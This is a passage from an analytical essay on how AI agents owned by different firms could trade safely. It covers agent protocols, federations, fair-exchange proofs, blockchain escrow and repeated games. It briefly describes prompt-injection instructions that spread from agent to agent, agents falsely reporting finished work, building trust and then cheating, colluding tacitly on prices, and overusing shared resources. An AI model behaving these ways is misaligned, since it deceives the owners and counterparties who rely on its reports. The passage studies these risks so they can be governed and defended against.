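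1. A finds B in ERC-8004's identity registry, which gives each agent a lasting identifier and a link to a description of its services. A separate reputation registry contains feedback from B's earlier customers.
2. A reads B's "agent card", a short file in A2A's format that lists what B can do, where to send messages and how to log in.
3. The two agents exchange A2A messages until they agree on a price of 70. B then opens a "task", whose status can change to working, completed or failed.
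4. A uses MCP to check the purchase against its firm's budget. The budget system tells A which functions it offers, runs the one A chooses and returns the result.
5. A pays. Under AP2 its owner has signed a "mandate", for example for data purchases up to 80, which shows the seller and the payment company that A has permission to spend the money.
6. B sends the file and marks the task as completed.
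7. C tests the file, using MCP to run the testing software, and posts a score in ERC-8004's validation registry. A leaves feedback about B.

Some of these steps have alternatives. Under x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, B's server could reply with a price when A requests the file, and A would repeat the request with a payment attached.

The protocols show well who sent what and who gave permission. But suppose a fifth of the records are duplicates. B has marked its own task as completed, and A2A has no judge to overrule it. C can post a low score, but ERC-8004 does not require anyone to act on it. FIPA's 2002 protocol had much the same limit, ending with a message to report failure.

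A also has no claim to compensation under the protocols. It may get its money back if it paid by card, but only because the card network can hold sellers to its own rules on disputed payments. The only punishment is bad feedback, which B's owner may be able to escape by registering a new agent with a clean record, as one would expect from Miller and Drexler's argument about blacklists.

Supporters of thin layers can reply that these gaps are deliberate. Miller and Drexler wanted foundations that support many policies, so that people could try competing solutions to the same problem. Walsh, in *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, reports a similar view from Ramesh Raskar of MIT, who leads a project on open networks of agents. Raskar lists reputation, insurance, legal help and dispute mediation among the services businesses could build for agents. A and B might pay C to judge their trade,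 while two other agents might prefer an insurer.

This is a good reason to keep judges out of the protocols. A judge that suits a dataset sale may be useless for a hotel booking, and a single built-in judge would be hard to replace. But a judge the parties choose still needs a way to collect from the loser, and C can't take 70 from B if B has already spent it.

### Trading without a platform

If agents can find each other and negotiate directly, they may not need the companies that now stand between buyers and sellers. Platforms such as Amazon and Expedia earn their fees partly by making millions of different businesses fit one format, so that customers can compare them. An agent that understands ordinary language could question each seller directly, whatever format the seller uses. A direct sale would avoid the platform's fee. If that fee is 15% of the dataset's price, B receives 59.50 instead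 of 70, and its gain from the sale falls from 20 to 9.50.

Direct contact would also make it easier to switch suppliers. People often stay with a mediocre accountant because they would have to explain their finances again to a new one, which an agent could do in seconds. Sellers could also sell parts of their products. B might sell A only the 300 records that A lacks, a deal too small to be worth a human's time.

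Many agents still work by clicking through websites designed for people, so they can ask for only what the web form allows. The full benefit requires sellers to have their own agents that can answer unusual requests. Those agents also have to be open to everyone, but the companies that supply them may prefer to keep them inside closed systems.

Even in an open system, platforms not only introduce buyers to sellers but also check who the sellers are, offer insurance, refund customers and settle disputes. The protocols largely leave out these other jobs. Even if eBay lost the business of matching bidders with sellers, it could still have customers who want someone to suspend bidders who don't pay.

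## The case for a federation of agents and their owners

Someone has to suspend the bidder who doesn't pay. A company like eBay or a state could do it, but so could a federation, in which traders give a common body that power and a short list of others and keep the rest for themselves. The firms that own agents A, B and C, for example, might let the common body define what counts as delivery and settle complaints, while each firm still decided what its agent buys and at what price.

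### Keeping more than one gives up

In *The Federative Principle and the Need to Reconstitute the Party of Revolution* (1863), the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon defines federation as a contract in which families, towns or states take on equal commitments to each other for one or more specific tasks. Members must gain at least as much from the union as they sacrifice to it and keep all their freedom except what the task requires. He considers a union a real federation only if its members keep more rights, authority and property than they give up.

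Several of his safeguards would carry over to the owners of agents:

- The common body starts services but does not go on running them. Proudhon's state fixes the value of coins and how much alloy they may contain, and towns mint them. A traders' federation could define a delivery receipt and leave its members to write the software.
- The common body's orders take effect only when the members' own governments approve them.
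- No member governs on behalf of the rest, which Proudhon thought would lead to despotism. A federation whose biggest platform ran the registry for everyone would fail this test.
- The powers of the centre shrink as new members join.

The last of these is surprising, because organisations usually add central staff as they grow. Proudhon thought it a law of history that authority becomes more intolerable the further it extends. A more ordinary reason is that three firms selling weather data can agree on many rules, while three thousand firms selling everything from weather data to medical images can agree on fewer. However, the larger group also has many more disputes with strangers.

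The need for members' approval is a bigger problem. If the common body orders B's firm to refund 70, B's firm can withhold its approval. Proudhon admitted that the Amphictyonic league, a federation in ancient Greece, could not suppress quarrels among its members. He also thought that peoples must live under domination until they can govern themselves by reason, so he was recommending federation to members who already behaved fairly well.

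Mikhail Bakunin, another anarchist, also took up the cause. He made federalism the first part of *Federalism, Socialism, Anti-Theologism*, the programme he proposed to a peace congress in Geneva in 1867. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom provided better evidence that members can govern themselves. She studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures, and found that users can sustain a resource without a central owner if their institutions meet certain conditions. She also helped develop the idea of polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in the same field.

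Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) identify three such conditions for AI agents in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report to Australia's industry department. The conditions are monitoring, enforceable quotas, and graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated breaches. Suppose ten agents share 1,000 database queries a day. If each uses 100, the supply lasts all day. If nine use queries at twice that rate, the supply runs out about halfway through the day. The tenth agent then has to stop too, so restraint by one owner achieves almost nothing.

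Language models seem prone to this mistake. In GovSim, a simulation in which groups of models harvest a shared fishery or pasture, models with neutral instructions quickly exhausted the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. This result probably overstates the danger for agents whose owners tell them to conserve, but owners often forget to give such instructions.

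Even a well-run commons needs outside authorities to recognise its members' right to run their own affairs. Garrido Merchán (2026) relies on this principle, another of Ostrom's, in *The Dignity-Centric Stack*, which proposes AI infrastructure under the common control of its participants. He concedes that such a commons binds only those who join it and has no recourse against a state that overrides it.

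### Hamilton's objection

Alexander Hamilton, one of the American founders, had watched a league of this kind struggle. Under the Articles of Confederation, the United States Congress could demand soldiers and money from the thirteen states but not raise either from individual citizens. In *Federalist 15* (1787), an essay urging New Yorkers to accept a new constitution, Hamilton blames this arrangement for the union's troubles.

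Hamilton argues that a law without a penalty for disobedience is only advice. A government can impose penalties through its courts or its army. Courts work on individuals, because an officer can arrest a man or seize his goods. But when a whole state disobeys, no court can ultimately make it comply, which leaves only the army. A league that can give orders only to its member governments must therefore tolerate disobedience or go to war with its own members. In practice, the resolutions of Congress were "mere recommendations which the States observe or disregard at their option". Hamilton's remedy was to give the union authority over citizens directly.

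In *The Federalist 16*, Hamilton claims that every other confederacy on record had suffered from the same fault, and that the more a confederacy relied on giving orders to governments, the more it suffered. In *The Federalist 21*, he lists the powers that Congress lacked and complains that it could not fine a disobedient state, suspend its privileges or punish it in any other constitutional way.

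This objection is very damaging to Proudhon, whose common body cannot act without its members' approval. It is less damaging to a federation of firms, because a firm like B's has no army and operates under a state whose courts can seize its assets. A federation could also collect a fine in advance by taking a deposit from every member, like the bond of 60 that would make cheating unprofitable for B. It could suspend members too, so it would have both of the powers that Hamilton found lacking.

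The objection still applies when a breach is worth far more than the deposit and no helpful court can reach the owner. If B's firm is abroad and stands to gain 10,000 from a breach, a deposit of 60 will not stop it.

### Binding owners or binding agents

In Hamilton's terms, owners resemble the states and agents resemble the citizens, so following his advice would seem to mean acting directly on agents rather than through their owners. A federation can block an agent this way, but it can deter only the owner. Citizens obey courts partly because they have money and liberty to lose, and an agent normally has neither. Reid and colleagues say that nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable.

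They therefore divide a federation's rules into two layers. The agreement layer is a contract that binds the organisations and covers obligations, liability and disputes. The infrastructure layer is the shared software that the agents work through. This software can reject a badly formed message, slow down an agent that uses too much of a resource, or suspend an agent. It resembles the governors of the old electronic institutions, which passed on only the messages that the rules allowed.

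Each layer would be weak by itself. Suppose B starts selling files full of duplicates to hundreds of customers. If the federation can only fine B's firm, B will go on selling while an arbitrator reads the complaints. If it can only suspend B, the firm can launch a replacement under a new name. With both layers, the federation can suspend B within seconds and collect the refunds from the firm later.

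An agent's owner can also break the rules without meaning to, a difficulty Hamilton did not face because his states knew they were disobeying. B's firm may sincerely promise fair dealing and tell B to maximise profit, and B may then exaggerate the quality of its data. Reid and colleagues call this the specification-execution gap, the difference between what an owner intended and how the agent interpreted its instructions. Fining the firm is still reasonable because it encourages the firm to test and supervise B, but no fine can guarantee that B will deal fairly.

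### Choosing who runs the common body

Members can run a federation directly when there are five of them, but fifty thousand need representatives, and whoever picks the representatives may end up controlling the federation. *Federated Assemblies* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) proposes picking them by lot. Its model is about people, but those people could be owners of agents.

People join one or more basic communities, which can form around a place, a topic or anything else. Communities can combine into federations, federations can combine into larger ones, and a community can belong to several federations at once. Each community or federation has a small assembly of *n* people. A federation must draw its assembly from the assemblies directly below it, so nobody can reach the top without also serving lower down.

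The lottery should meet three conditions:

1. Everyone has the same chance of a seat. In a federation of *N* people, that chance is *n*/*N*.
2. On average, each community gets at least its proportional share of the seats. Someone who belongs to two of the federation's communities counts as half a person in each.
3. In every single draw, each community gets at least its share rounded down. If there are ten seats, a community with 28% of the population always gets at least two.

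Suppose a federation has five owners. Ana, Ben and Cleo own agents that sell data, and Cleo, Dev and Eli own agents that test it. The sellers' assembly, the testers' assembly and the federal assembly have one seat each. The obvious way to fill the federal seat favors Cleo. The sellers and the testers each draw one representative at random, and a coin toss decides which of the two also gets the federal seat. Cleo has a 1/3 chance of getting it because she is in both draws, while everyone else has a 1/6 chance.

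Halpern and colleagues would instead shuffle all five into one random order and give each seat to the highest-placed eligible person. If the order is Dev, Ana, Cleo, Eli, Ben, then Ana represents the sellers, while Dev represents both the testers and the federation. Each person now has a 1/5 chance of getting the federal seat. The winner always comes first in their own community too, so they already sit in its assembly. Counting Cleo as half a person, the sellers' fair share is half the federal seat, and their representative gets that seat 3/5 of the time. The third condition makes no difference here, because half a seat rounds down to zero.

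For larger assemblies, they prove that a lottery can meet the first two conditions in any structure of this kind, as long as every set of people with identical memberships has at least *n* people. The third condition is harder to add, but they prove that a lottery can meet all three in a simple hierarchy, such as cities within states, where each person belongs to one city. If people within each region also organise by topic, their method comes within one seat of the third condition, given further assumptions about group sizes. Nobody knows whether a suitable lottery always exists when communities overlap in arbitrary ways. A computer search found one in 6,385 of 6,400 random cases and did not finish in the other 15.

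A lottery would make it hard for a rich firm to buy control. But a firm with a million agents might refuse to join if its owner had the same chance of a seat as someone with one agent. Giving seats in proportion to the number of agents would be worse, since owners could gain seats by copying their agents. Fake owners would cause the same problem, which Halpern and colleagues suggest addressing by building the system from small communities whose members know each other. They also leave open who would set up the assemblies and pay for them. An assembly can only make decisions, so even a perfectly fair one would still need the deposits and suspensions that answer Hamilton's objection.

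### What an owner loses at the firm's boundary

Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance by asking what rules any two agents in a system are certain to share.

| Tier | Who governs | What an owner controls | What lies beyond its control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | All the agents' goals and permissions, tests of the whole system, the power to stop it | Little, though agents that are safe alone can still fail together |
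| Federated governance | Several organisations under shared terms | Its own agents' permissions, message filters and approvals | Other members' agents and records, and a deal or data transfer once it is complete |
| Open environments | No common authority | Its own agent's tools, goals and defences | Who the other side is and whether it follows any standard |

Their middle tier is broader than federation in Proudhon's sense because it includes marketplaces such as Amazon's. Sellers there govern their own agents, but one company sets the terms for everyone, which Proudhon would call government by one member.

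A firm can leave the top tier without noticing. Suppose it builds a help desk for human customers, and some customers start sending their own agents. The system now contains agents that the firm does not control and never tested.

Once agents deal with other firms' agents, misunderstandings are harder to catch. One firm may use "delivered" to mean that it has sent the file, while another means that the file has passed its tests. A standard form does not help if the two agents mean different things by the same box. Attacks also spread further. An attacker can hide instructions in a message that make each agent pass them on to the next, and no single firm can see the whole path. Researchers counted 506 attempts to plant such instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

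Mistakes also become harder to undo. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realises days later that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit in its own system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company could have cancelled the order if the seller were another of its departments, but now it has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The agent could have prevented this by checking the limit again before it committed, and the marketplace could have limited the damage with a cooling-off period.

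Other failures arise because the owners' interests conflict. An agent may claim to have finished a job that it hasn't, or build up trust over many small deals and then cheat on a large one. Selling agents may also learn to keep prices high without communicating, if each finds that its rivals match every price cut. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by about 36% after stations with only one or two competitors adopted pricing software. That software was not based on language models, but the mechanism does not depend on the type of software. The selling agents' owners profit from the higher prices, so they have no reason to look for this failure.

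Agents can do damage even if they never deal with each other. If thousands of shopping agents all switch to the cheapest energy supplier at once, that supplier may raise its price to cope with the demand, which sends them all to the next supplier, and so on. Each agent is doing its job properly, and no single owner can see the cycle.

Much of the evidence for these failures comes from simulations or from markets with older software. Few business deals so far have had agents on both sides. Walmart, for example, uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers still use people. The failures are plausible, though nobody knows how common they will be.

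The proposed remedies conflict with two of Proudhon's principles. He wanted the centre to lose power as the union grew, but collusion and mass switching are visible only in data from many members, so the centre of a larger federation has more to watch. Reid and colleagues would require members to share what they learn from monitoring their agents. Proudhon also wanted public administration to be open to scrutiny, but Reid and colleagues would keep secret the thresholds at which the system limits use of a shared resource, because agents could otherwise game them.

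A federation could reduce this conflict by collecting only what each problem requires. In a 2025 trial with Swift, the network that carries messages between banks, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. But banks all want to catch fraudsters, whereas sellers who profit from high prices will be much less willing to help expose those prices.

### The least a federation needs

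To turn an exchange layer into a federation, its users would need to add at least common rules, a way to admit and expel members, a way to judge disputes, and a right to leave.

The federation takes a deposit for each agent it admits and checks that the agent has an owner who can answer for it. If an expelled agent could rejoin under a new name at no cost, expulsion would have little effect.

The common rules can be short. For data sales, they might define delivery, the time limit for complaints, and how much authority an agent must prove it has before it commits its owner. Each rule should solve a problem that members cannot solve separately. A and B can agree on the price of a dataset themselves, so the rules don't need to cover it.

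Adjudication requires someone whose reading of the rules is final, since both firms may believe that their agents behaved correctly. It also requires records that can be matched across firms. Reid and colleagues suggest that each firm sign the records of its own agents' actions. A signature stops B's firm from changing its account later, but it does not prove that B sent a good file, so the adjudicator would still need C, or a similar party, to test the file.

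Expulsion works by taking away future business. B gains 20 from each honest sale and an extra 50 from cheating, so without a deposit, expulsion deters B only if B expects to lose at least three future sales. It would not deter a seller that was about to retire. It also depends on the other members refusing to deal with B, even when B has the best data.

The right to leave keeps the common body dependent on its members' consent. *FaaS* (Schiavo, Sassone and colleagues, 2016), a design for linking the cloud systems of companies and public bodies, gives all members equal authority and makes leaving a normal operation. The right needs limits, because otherwise B could take A's 70, resign and keep both the money and the data. A federation can let members leave at any time but hold their deposits until they have completed their open trades and answered any complaints. It should also let them take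 their trading records with them, since a firm that has to rebuild its reputation isn't really free to leave.

Even with these limits, members can leave to avoid a rule that costs them money. Sellers who profit from high prices may resign when the federation starts to examine their pricing, and deposits from old trades will not bring them back. The federation also has no power over a firm that never joined, such as one that keeps buying faster agents after the other nine have agreed to stop.

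## Whether an exchange can be safe without a trusted third party

Suppose A and B belong to no federation and have no court in common. They could still trade if they found a way to swap the money and the file that protects each of them when the other cheats. Computer scientists call this the fair exchange problem. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, set three requirements for a solution:

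1. If both agents follow the protocol, want the trade and have the items they described, each ends up with the other's item.
2. An agent that follows the protocol always reaches a definite end, either success or cancellation.
3. If one side breaks the protocol or its item doesn't match the description, no honest agent gains or loses anything valuable.

Agents that never trade satisfy the last two. Meeting all three is much harder, and without a third party it is impossible in general.

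### Why it is impossible

Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that no protocol can guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party. Suppose A is buying a file from B, and they send messages back and forth with no third party. Some message must be the first to give one of them everything it needs. If B receives that message, B can collect the money and stop before A has enough to use the file. Sending the file in tiny pieces doesn't help, since one side will still have enough before the other does.

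Pagnia and Gärtner found a different obstacle in 1999, and theirs applies even to honest agents. Torabi Dashti and Mauw, in *Fair Exchange*, a survey with the same title, explain that the result assumes one agent may crash and that messages may take any length of time to arrive. The proof connects fair exchange to consensus, the problem of getting several computers to settle on the same value. Roughly, it works like this:

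1. Two computers each propose a number.
2. If they had a fair exchange protocol, they could use it to swap proposals, then apply the same rule to the pair, such as taking the smaller number. They would then have reached consensus.
3. An earlier theorem shows that no procedure can guarantee consensus under these conditions if even one computer may crash.
4. So no procedure can guarantee fair exchange either.

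The underlying problem is that an agent A waiting for a reply can't tell whether its partner is slow or has failed. A may give up when the file is already on its way, or wait forever.

The withholding argument is the more serious one for agents with different owners. A and B can avoid much of the trouble with crashes by using a fast, reliable network and setting deadlines, but a deadline doesn't stop B from keeping the last message. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even when messages arrive on time, fair exchange is impossible unless the agents can identify someone they all already trust. The crash argument still matters because it means that training agents to be honest would not be enough to make every exchange fair.

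Orzan and Torabi Dashti (2008) later qualified the link with consensus in *Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus*. They showed that some tools for detecting crashes solve fair exchange but not consensus, while others do the reverse. Many had believed that fair exchange was generally the harder problem. A preprint called *Two Party Fair Exchange* claims to achieve "a notion of Strong Fairness" without a third party. The strength of that claim depends heavily on how the preprint defines the notion, because the withholding argument rules out any protocol that meets all three requirements with certainty.

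### Making it unprofitable to leave

These proofs are about protecting an agent from an opponent that will cheat whenever it can. Most agents' owners care about money, so a weaker standard may be good enough. Under this standard, a trade is safe if, at every step, neither side would gain more by leaving than leaving would cost it.

If A pays the full 70 first, B can leave with 120 instead of 70, so B's exit cost must be at least 50 for the trade to be safe. If B delivers first, A's exit cost must be at least 70. The trade is therefore easier to make safe when A pays first.

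When agents can leave an exchange without penalty, neither order of transfers is safe, because the agent that transfers last would rather keep its item if it values the item at all.

A and B can reduce the temptation by splitting the trade. Suppose they divide the file and the payment into five equal parts, and A pays 14 before each delivery. If B completes the trade, it ends up with 70. The table shows what B would have if it left just after each payment.

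| Payment | A has paid | Data B still has, at its value to B | B leaves with | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 50 | 64 | −6 |
| 2 | 28 | 40 | 68 | −2 |
| 3 | 42 | 30 | 72 | 2 |
| 4 | 56 | 20 | 76 | 6 |
| 5 | 70 | 10 | 80 | 10 |

An exit cost of 10 now makes the trade safe, whereas B needed an exit cost of 50 before. The required exit cost would fall to 1 with fifty parts and 0.10 with five hundred, but it would never reach zero.

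Even a small temptation can ruin the trade if an agent loses nothing by leaving. A can work out that B will keep the last part, so A won't make the last payment. The fourth part then becomes the last one, and B gains 10 by keeping it. The same reasoning applies to the third part, the second and the first, so two perfectly calculating agents would never start. In practice some agents would take the risk for the first few parts, but it would be better to find a way to make leaving cost 10.

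Splitting also adds transfers, each of which takes time and may carry a fee. Some goods are useless in pieces, such as the answer to a single question. Protocols that release information gradually have existed since the 1980s, but Torabi Dashti and Mauw note that they need many messages and still only approximate a fair exchange.

Another approach is to make the last item worthless to whoever holds it. Torabi Dashti and Mauw give the example of a passenger who doesn't want to pay a taxi driver in advance. She tears a 100-euro note in two, gives him one half and promises the other on arrival. Her half is then worthless to her, so she has no reason to keep it. This works if both people care only about money. A malicious passenger could still walk off with her half, and a malicious driver could refuse to drive once she had torn the note.

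The agents could also raise the exit cost. With reputation locking, the registry that holds B's trading record would hide it from other buyers until A confirmed delivery. If B expects to earn at least 50 from future customers who would check that record, it has no reason to leave. But A could receive a good file and then demand money before confirming delivery. A and B would have to trust the registry to keep the record locked, and they would probably need someone to decide whether A was lying. A deposit has a similar effect and also needs someone to hold it.

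### A third party that usually stays out

If A and B accept a third party, the simplest method is for each to send its item to C, which checks both items and passes them on. C has to handle every trade, which makes it a bottleneck and an attractive target for attackers.

Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol that needs the third party only if someone cheats or crashes. They designed it for exchanging digital signatures, which might represent an electronic cheque or an airline ticket. Either player can force a timely and fair ending without the other's help. Later protocols of this kind mostly share a structure that Torabi Dashti and Mauw describe, and in the data trade it would look like this:

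1. A sends B a signed payment in a form that only C can unlock.
2. B sends A the encrypted file, with a copy of the key that only C can unlock.
3. A sends the payment in usable form.
4. B sends the key in usable form.

C learns of the trade only if something goes wrong. If A gets no answer to its first message, it can ask C to cancel. If B never gets the usable payment, or A never gets the usable key, that agent can show C the messages so far, and C will unlock both items and complete the trade. C must remember each decision so that it doesn't cancel a trade for one agent and complete it for the other. It may have to keep its records of disputes almost indefinitely.

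Among other things, the agents still have to trust that C can repair a failed exchange, either by producing the missing item or by cancelling the one already sent. If C can do neither, an optimistic exchange is impossible. Many card payments are reversible, but no one can reliably take back a dataset, because A may have kept a copy. Pagnia and colleagues therefore advise sending the revocable item first, so A should pay by card before B delivers the dataset.

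C may also find that B locked up a string of junk instead of the key. C can then prove that B cheated but can't give A the file, so A has to take the proof to a court or another outside authority. The agents also need a dependable way to reach C. Torabi Dashti and Mauw suggest that those who can't reach C by computer could use the post.

C could also take B's side. Asokan has proposed protocols that let a victim prove C's misconduct to an external court, which puts another authority behind C. Dividing C's job among several arbiters would mean that nobody has to trust any one of them completely, but *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010) shows that arbiters who work independently can't guarantee fairness if the protocol has no deadlines. With deadlines and roughly synchronised clocks, the method can work if enough arbiters are honest.

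In the protocol above, C can complete or cancel this one trade because A and B have given it the means to do so, but it has no power over anything else they own. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) describes the third party as an agent with absolute authority, because it must have enough leverage to make the other side comply. On this view, calling C only in disputes saves money but doesn't reduce its power. That seems to overstate the power C needs in this protocol, though it would need much more to make B hand over a file that B had never locked up.

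Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair, timely and optimistic protocol, an optimistic player gives its opponent an advantage. If A waits before calling C, B may be able to choose for a while whether the deal goes ahead, and could use that time to look for a buyer who will pay more than 70. Neither side loses its item, so the exchange is still fair in the technical sense.

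### Who checks the file

All these protocols assume that somebody can tell whether an item is the right one. Anyone can easily verify a digital signature by calculation, but checking a dataset is much harder. Pagnia and colleagues say researchers often neglect this problem. It is likely to cause more trouble in ordinary trades than the mathematics of the last message.

A could write a program that tests the file and ask C to run it before the exchange. But the program might secretly send the file to A and then report that the file failed the test, so that A gets the data without giving anything in return. C could prevent this by running the program in a sealed environment, but that would also block legitimate tests that need to look something up online.

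B can cheat too. Suppose the test checks for keywords, and B wants to see it beforehand to make sure it is harmless. B can then write a worthless text that contains all the keywords. The exchange would be fair by the formal definition because the file passes the agreed test, but A would have paid 70 for a text it can't use.

Different parties can handle the testing and the exchange. For example, a specialist could examine the data while a separate service held the money. This limits what either of them can do alone, but A and B now have to trust two parties.

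### Letting a blockchain hold the money

A hash-locked exchange replaces C with a program on a blockchain. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Anyone can calculate it from the data, but working backwards is practically impossible. The trade would go as follows:

1. B encrypts the file and sends it to A, together with the hash of the key.
2. A locks 70 in the program. The program will pay B if B publishes a key with that hash by Friday, and otherwise it will return the money to A.
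3. B publishes the key and collects the 70.
4. A reads the key on the blockchain and opens the file.

B can't collect the money without revealing the key, so the two transfers happen in one step and B has no last part to withhold. Other people can read the key too, but they don't have the encrypted file.

Two agents can use the same method to swap tokens on different blockchains. A picks a secret and locks its tokens under the secret's hash until Friday, and B locks its own under the same hash until Wednesday. A has to reveal the secret by Wednesday to collect B's tokens, which leaves B at least two days to collect A's with it.

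This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the blockchain is itself a third party. *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (2022) calls it a distributed trusted third party. A and B have to trust that enough of the computers maintaining it are honest and will process transactions on time. If B publishes the key but the network is too busy to record it before the deadline, A may see the key and still get its money back. Both agents also have to trust the program's code. The hash proves only that B released the key it promised, so A still needs some assurance about the file.

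One side also has to pay a network fee to open the exchange, trusting the other to continue, and the protocols' definitions of fairness have ignored that cost. In December 2021, a seller using FairSwap, a protocol for selling files on the Ethereum blockchain, paid about $349 to open one exchange, roughly five times the price of the dataset if that price is in dollars. Fees vary greatly by month and network, but if the other side can leave at any time, no protocol can guarantee that whoever opened the exchange won't lose the fee. Fees also make it expensive to split a trade into many small parts.

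Still, such a program is probably the best answer that supporters of a thin layer have for payments and tokens. It controls only what the agents lock in it. It applies its rules without favouritism, and both sides can read them before they commit.

### Replacing an adviser with conversation

Sometimes agents only want a mediator's confidential advice, such as a price for the data, and don't need anyone to hold their goods. Companies can hire an auditing firm for this, but agents that form new groups every few minutes may not have time to find a mediator they all trust. Could they get the same recommendation just by talking to each other?

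In many cases, agents can exchange safely without a trusted third party by splitting secrets among themselves. Suppose the secret is the number 60 and there are four agents. The secret is at position 0 on a straight line that passes through 70, 80, 90 and 100 at positions 1 to 4, and each agent gets one of those four values. It takes two points to fix a line, so no agent can find the secret alone. Real systems use a special arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the secret. Agents can also calculate with numbers split in this way, which lets them work out a recommended price without anyone seeing the private values behind it.

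The extra points protect the group from liars. If the second agent reports 95 instead of 80, the other three points still lie on a line, so everyone can see which report is false. With only three agents, the points 70, 95 and 90 don't lie on a line, so the group can detect that one agent lied, but it can't tell which one or correct the lie.

In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern work out how large the group has to be in general. Their group of *n* agents includes *k* self-interested agents that, like the people in the taxi, will collude if they benefit, and *t* malicious agents whose aims nobody knows. Nothing the agents say binds them, so game theorists call their conversation "cheap talk".

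| What the agents have | Size of group | Fewest agents if *k* = *t* = 1 | How well talk replaces the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private channels only | *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | 7 | Exactly |
| Known preferences and a punishment strategy | *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | 6 | Exactly |
| A way to broadcast to everyone | *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | 5 | Approximately |
| Cryptography | *n* > *k* + 3*t* | 5 | Approximately |
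| Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | *n* > *k* + *t* | 3 | Approximately |

"Approximately" means that an agent might gain by deviating, but only by an amount that the designers can make as small as they like. A public-key infrastructure certifies which cryptographic key belongs to which agent. For the cryptography row, the formal theorem also assumes a punishment strategy, although the paper's introduction doesn't mention it.

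A punishment strategy is an action the rest of the group can take that leaves deviators worse off than if they had cooperated. In a buying group, the others might all refuse to buy. This works like a sanction that needs no authority. It lets six agents do the job of seven, because it is then enough to detect some of the lies without correcting them. But refusing to buy also hurts the honest agents. Abraham and colleagues don't require the punishment to be in the punishers' own interest, so an owner might reasonably doubt that the others would carry it out.

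Abraham and colleagues prove that in groups too small for the first row but large enough for the second, no protocol with a fixed maximum number of rounds works for every game. If there is a limit, the threat of punishment stops working at some point before the end, much as B has nothing to lose once A has made its final payment. The agents therefore have to use randomness to decide how long the conversation lasts. It can be short on average, but its length has no guaranteed limit.

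Two agents on their own can also use cryptography to approximate a mediator, but without a punishment strategy, they may need a longer conversation to reduce the possible gain from cheating. A and B faced the same trade-off when they split the dataset into more parts.

Below the lower limits in the table, talk can't replace the mediator in at least one game, but it may be able to in many others. A group of five with only private channels would therefore need to check its particular problem before concluding that it needs an outside mediator.

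A more important limitation is that a mediator only advises. In this model the agents talk, and then each chooses its own action. Seven agents could agree on a price of 70 without a mediator, but B could still take the money and send nothing.

A group can do more when the goods are purely digital, because its members can hold the goods as shared secrets. Torabi Dashti and Mauw report that a fair exchange is possible if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious and every pair has a direct channel that delivers messages on time. A and B could recruit two helpers and trade safely if at most one of the four was malicious. The group would replace the third party, and no single member would need everyone's trust.

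These results count agents, but their guarantees depend on how many are separately controlled. If B's owner secretly runs three agents in a group of seven, the group has three potential colluders where it planned for one. The agents need a way to know who is behind each key, and the public-key infrastructure in the table's last row certifies keys without necessarily checking that each has a different owner. Abraham and colleagues concede that their results shift trust from the mediator to this infrastructure, though they think many people would find it more trustworthy than an intermediary and easier to work with. It also requires much less trust, because a dishonest certifier could let an impostor into the group but couldn't read the agents' private values just by issuing certificates, and wouldn't set the price.

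## Whether obligations can be enforced without a central authority

A swap ends once both sides have what they wanted, but many business promises last much longer. Suppose one firm agrees to sell another a fresh dataset every week, and the buyer promises never to pass the data on. A third party can hold each week's payment until the file arrives, but it can't enforce the promise of secrecy in the same way, because there is no point at which the buyer has finished keeping it.

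Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, distinguish enforcement by a single authority, by other agents and by the agent itself. Any of them can make a breach impossible or sanction it afterwards. Yan and colleagues think a single authority becomes impractical in large, scattered systems, so they want agents to sanction each other.

Enforcement by other agents works only if whoever acts last has its own reason to act. In one example, an agent called Alice has three seconds to do a job. If she misses the deadline, she owes a fine, and another agent, Bob, has two seconds to collect it. If Bob fails, the rules call for his removal from the system, but they don't oblige anyone to remove him.

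### When keeping a promise pays

The simplest reason to keep a promise is that the other side will stop dealing with you if you break it. Let *g* be what an agent gains by cheating once, and *c* what it earns from each later round of honest dealing. Future rounds are worth less than present ones, partly because the relationship might end first. If next round's *c* is worth δ*c* today, where δ is a number between 0 and 1, the round after that is worth δ²*c*, and so on. The total is

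*S* = δ*c* + δ²*c* + δ³*c* + …

Multiplying *S* by δ gives the same series without its first term, so *S* − δ*S* = δ*c*, and *S* = δ*c*/(1 − δ). If cheating once ends the relationship for good, keeping faith pays when

*g* ≤ δ*c*/(1 − δ)

B gains an extra 50 by cheating and earns 20 from each honest sale. If the arrangement has a 90% chance of surviving from one week to the next, and B ignores interest, δ is 0.9 and B's future sales are worth 180, so B does better by staying honest. If the chance is only 50%, those sales are worth 20 and B does better by cheating. The break-even chance is about 71%.

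If the firms know which week will be their last, their relationship will unravel from the end, as with the dataset that B delivered in parts. A high δ also makes honesty possible without guaranteeing it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that repetition can sustain outcomes that are better for everyone if δ is high enough, but notes that universal cheating remains stable too. If each firm expects the other to cheat, neither gains by being the only honest one.

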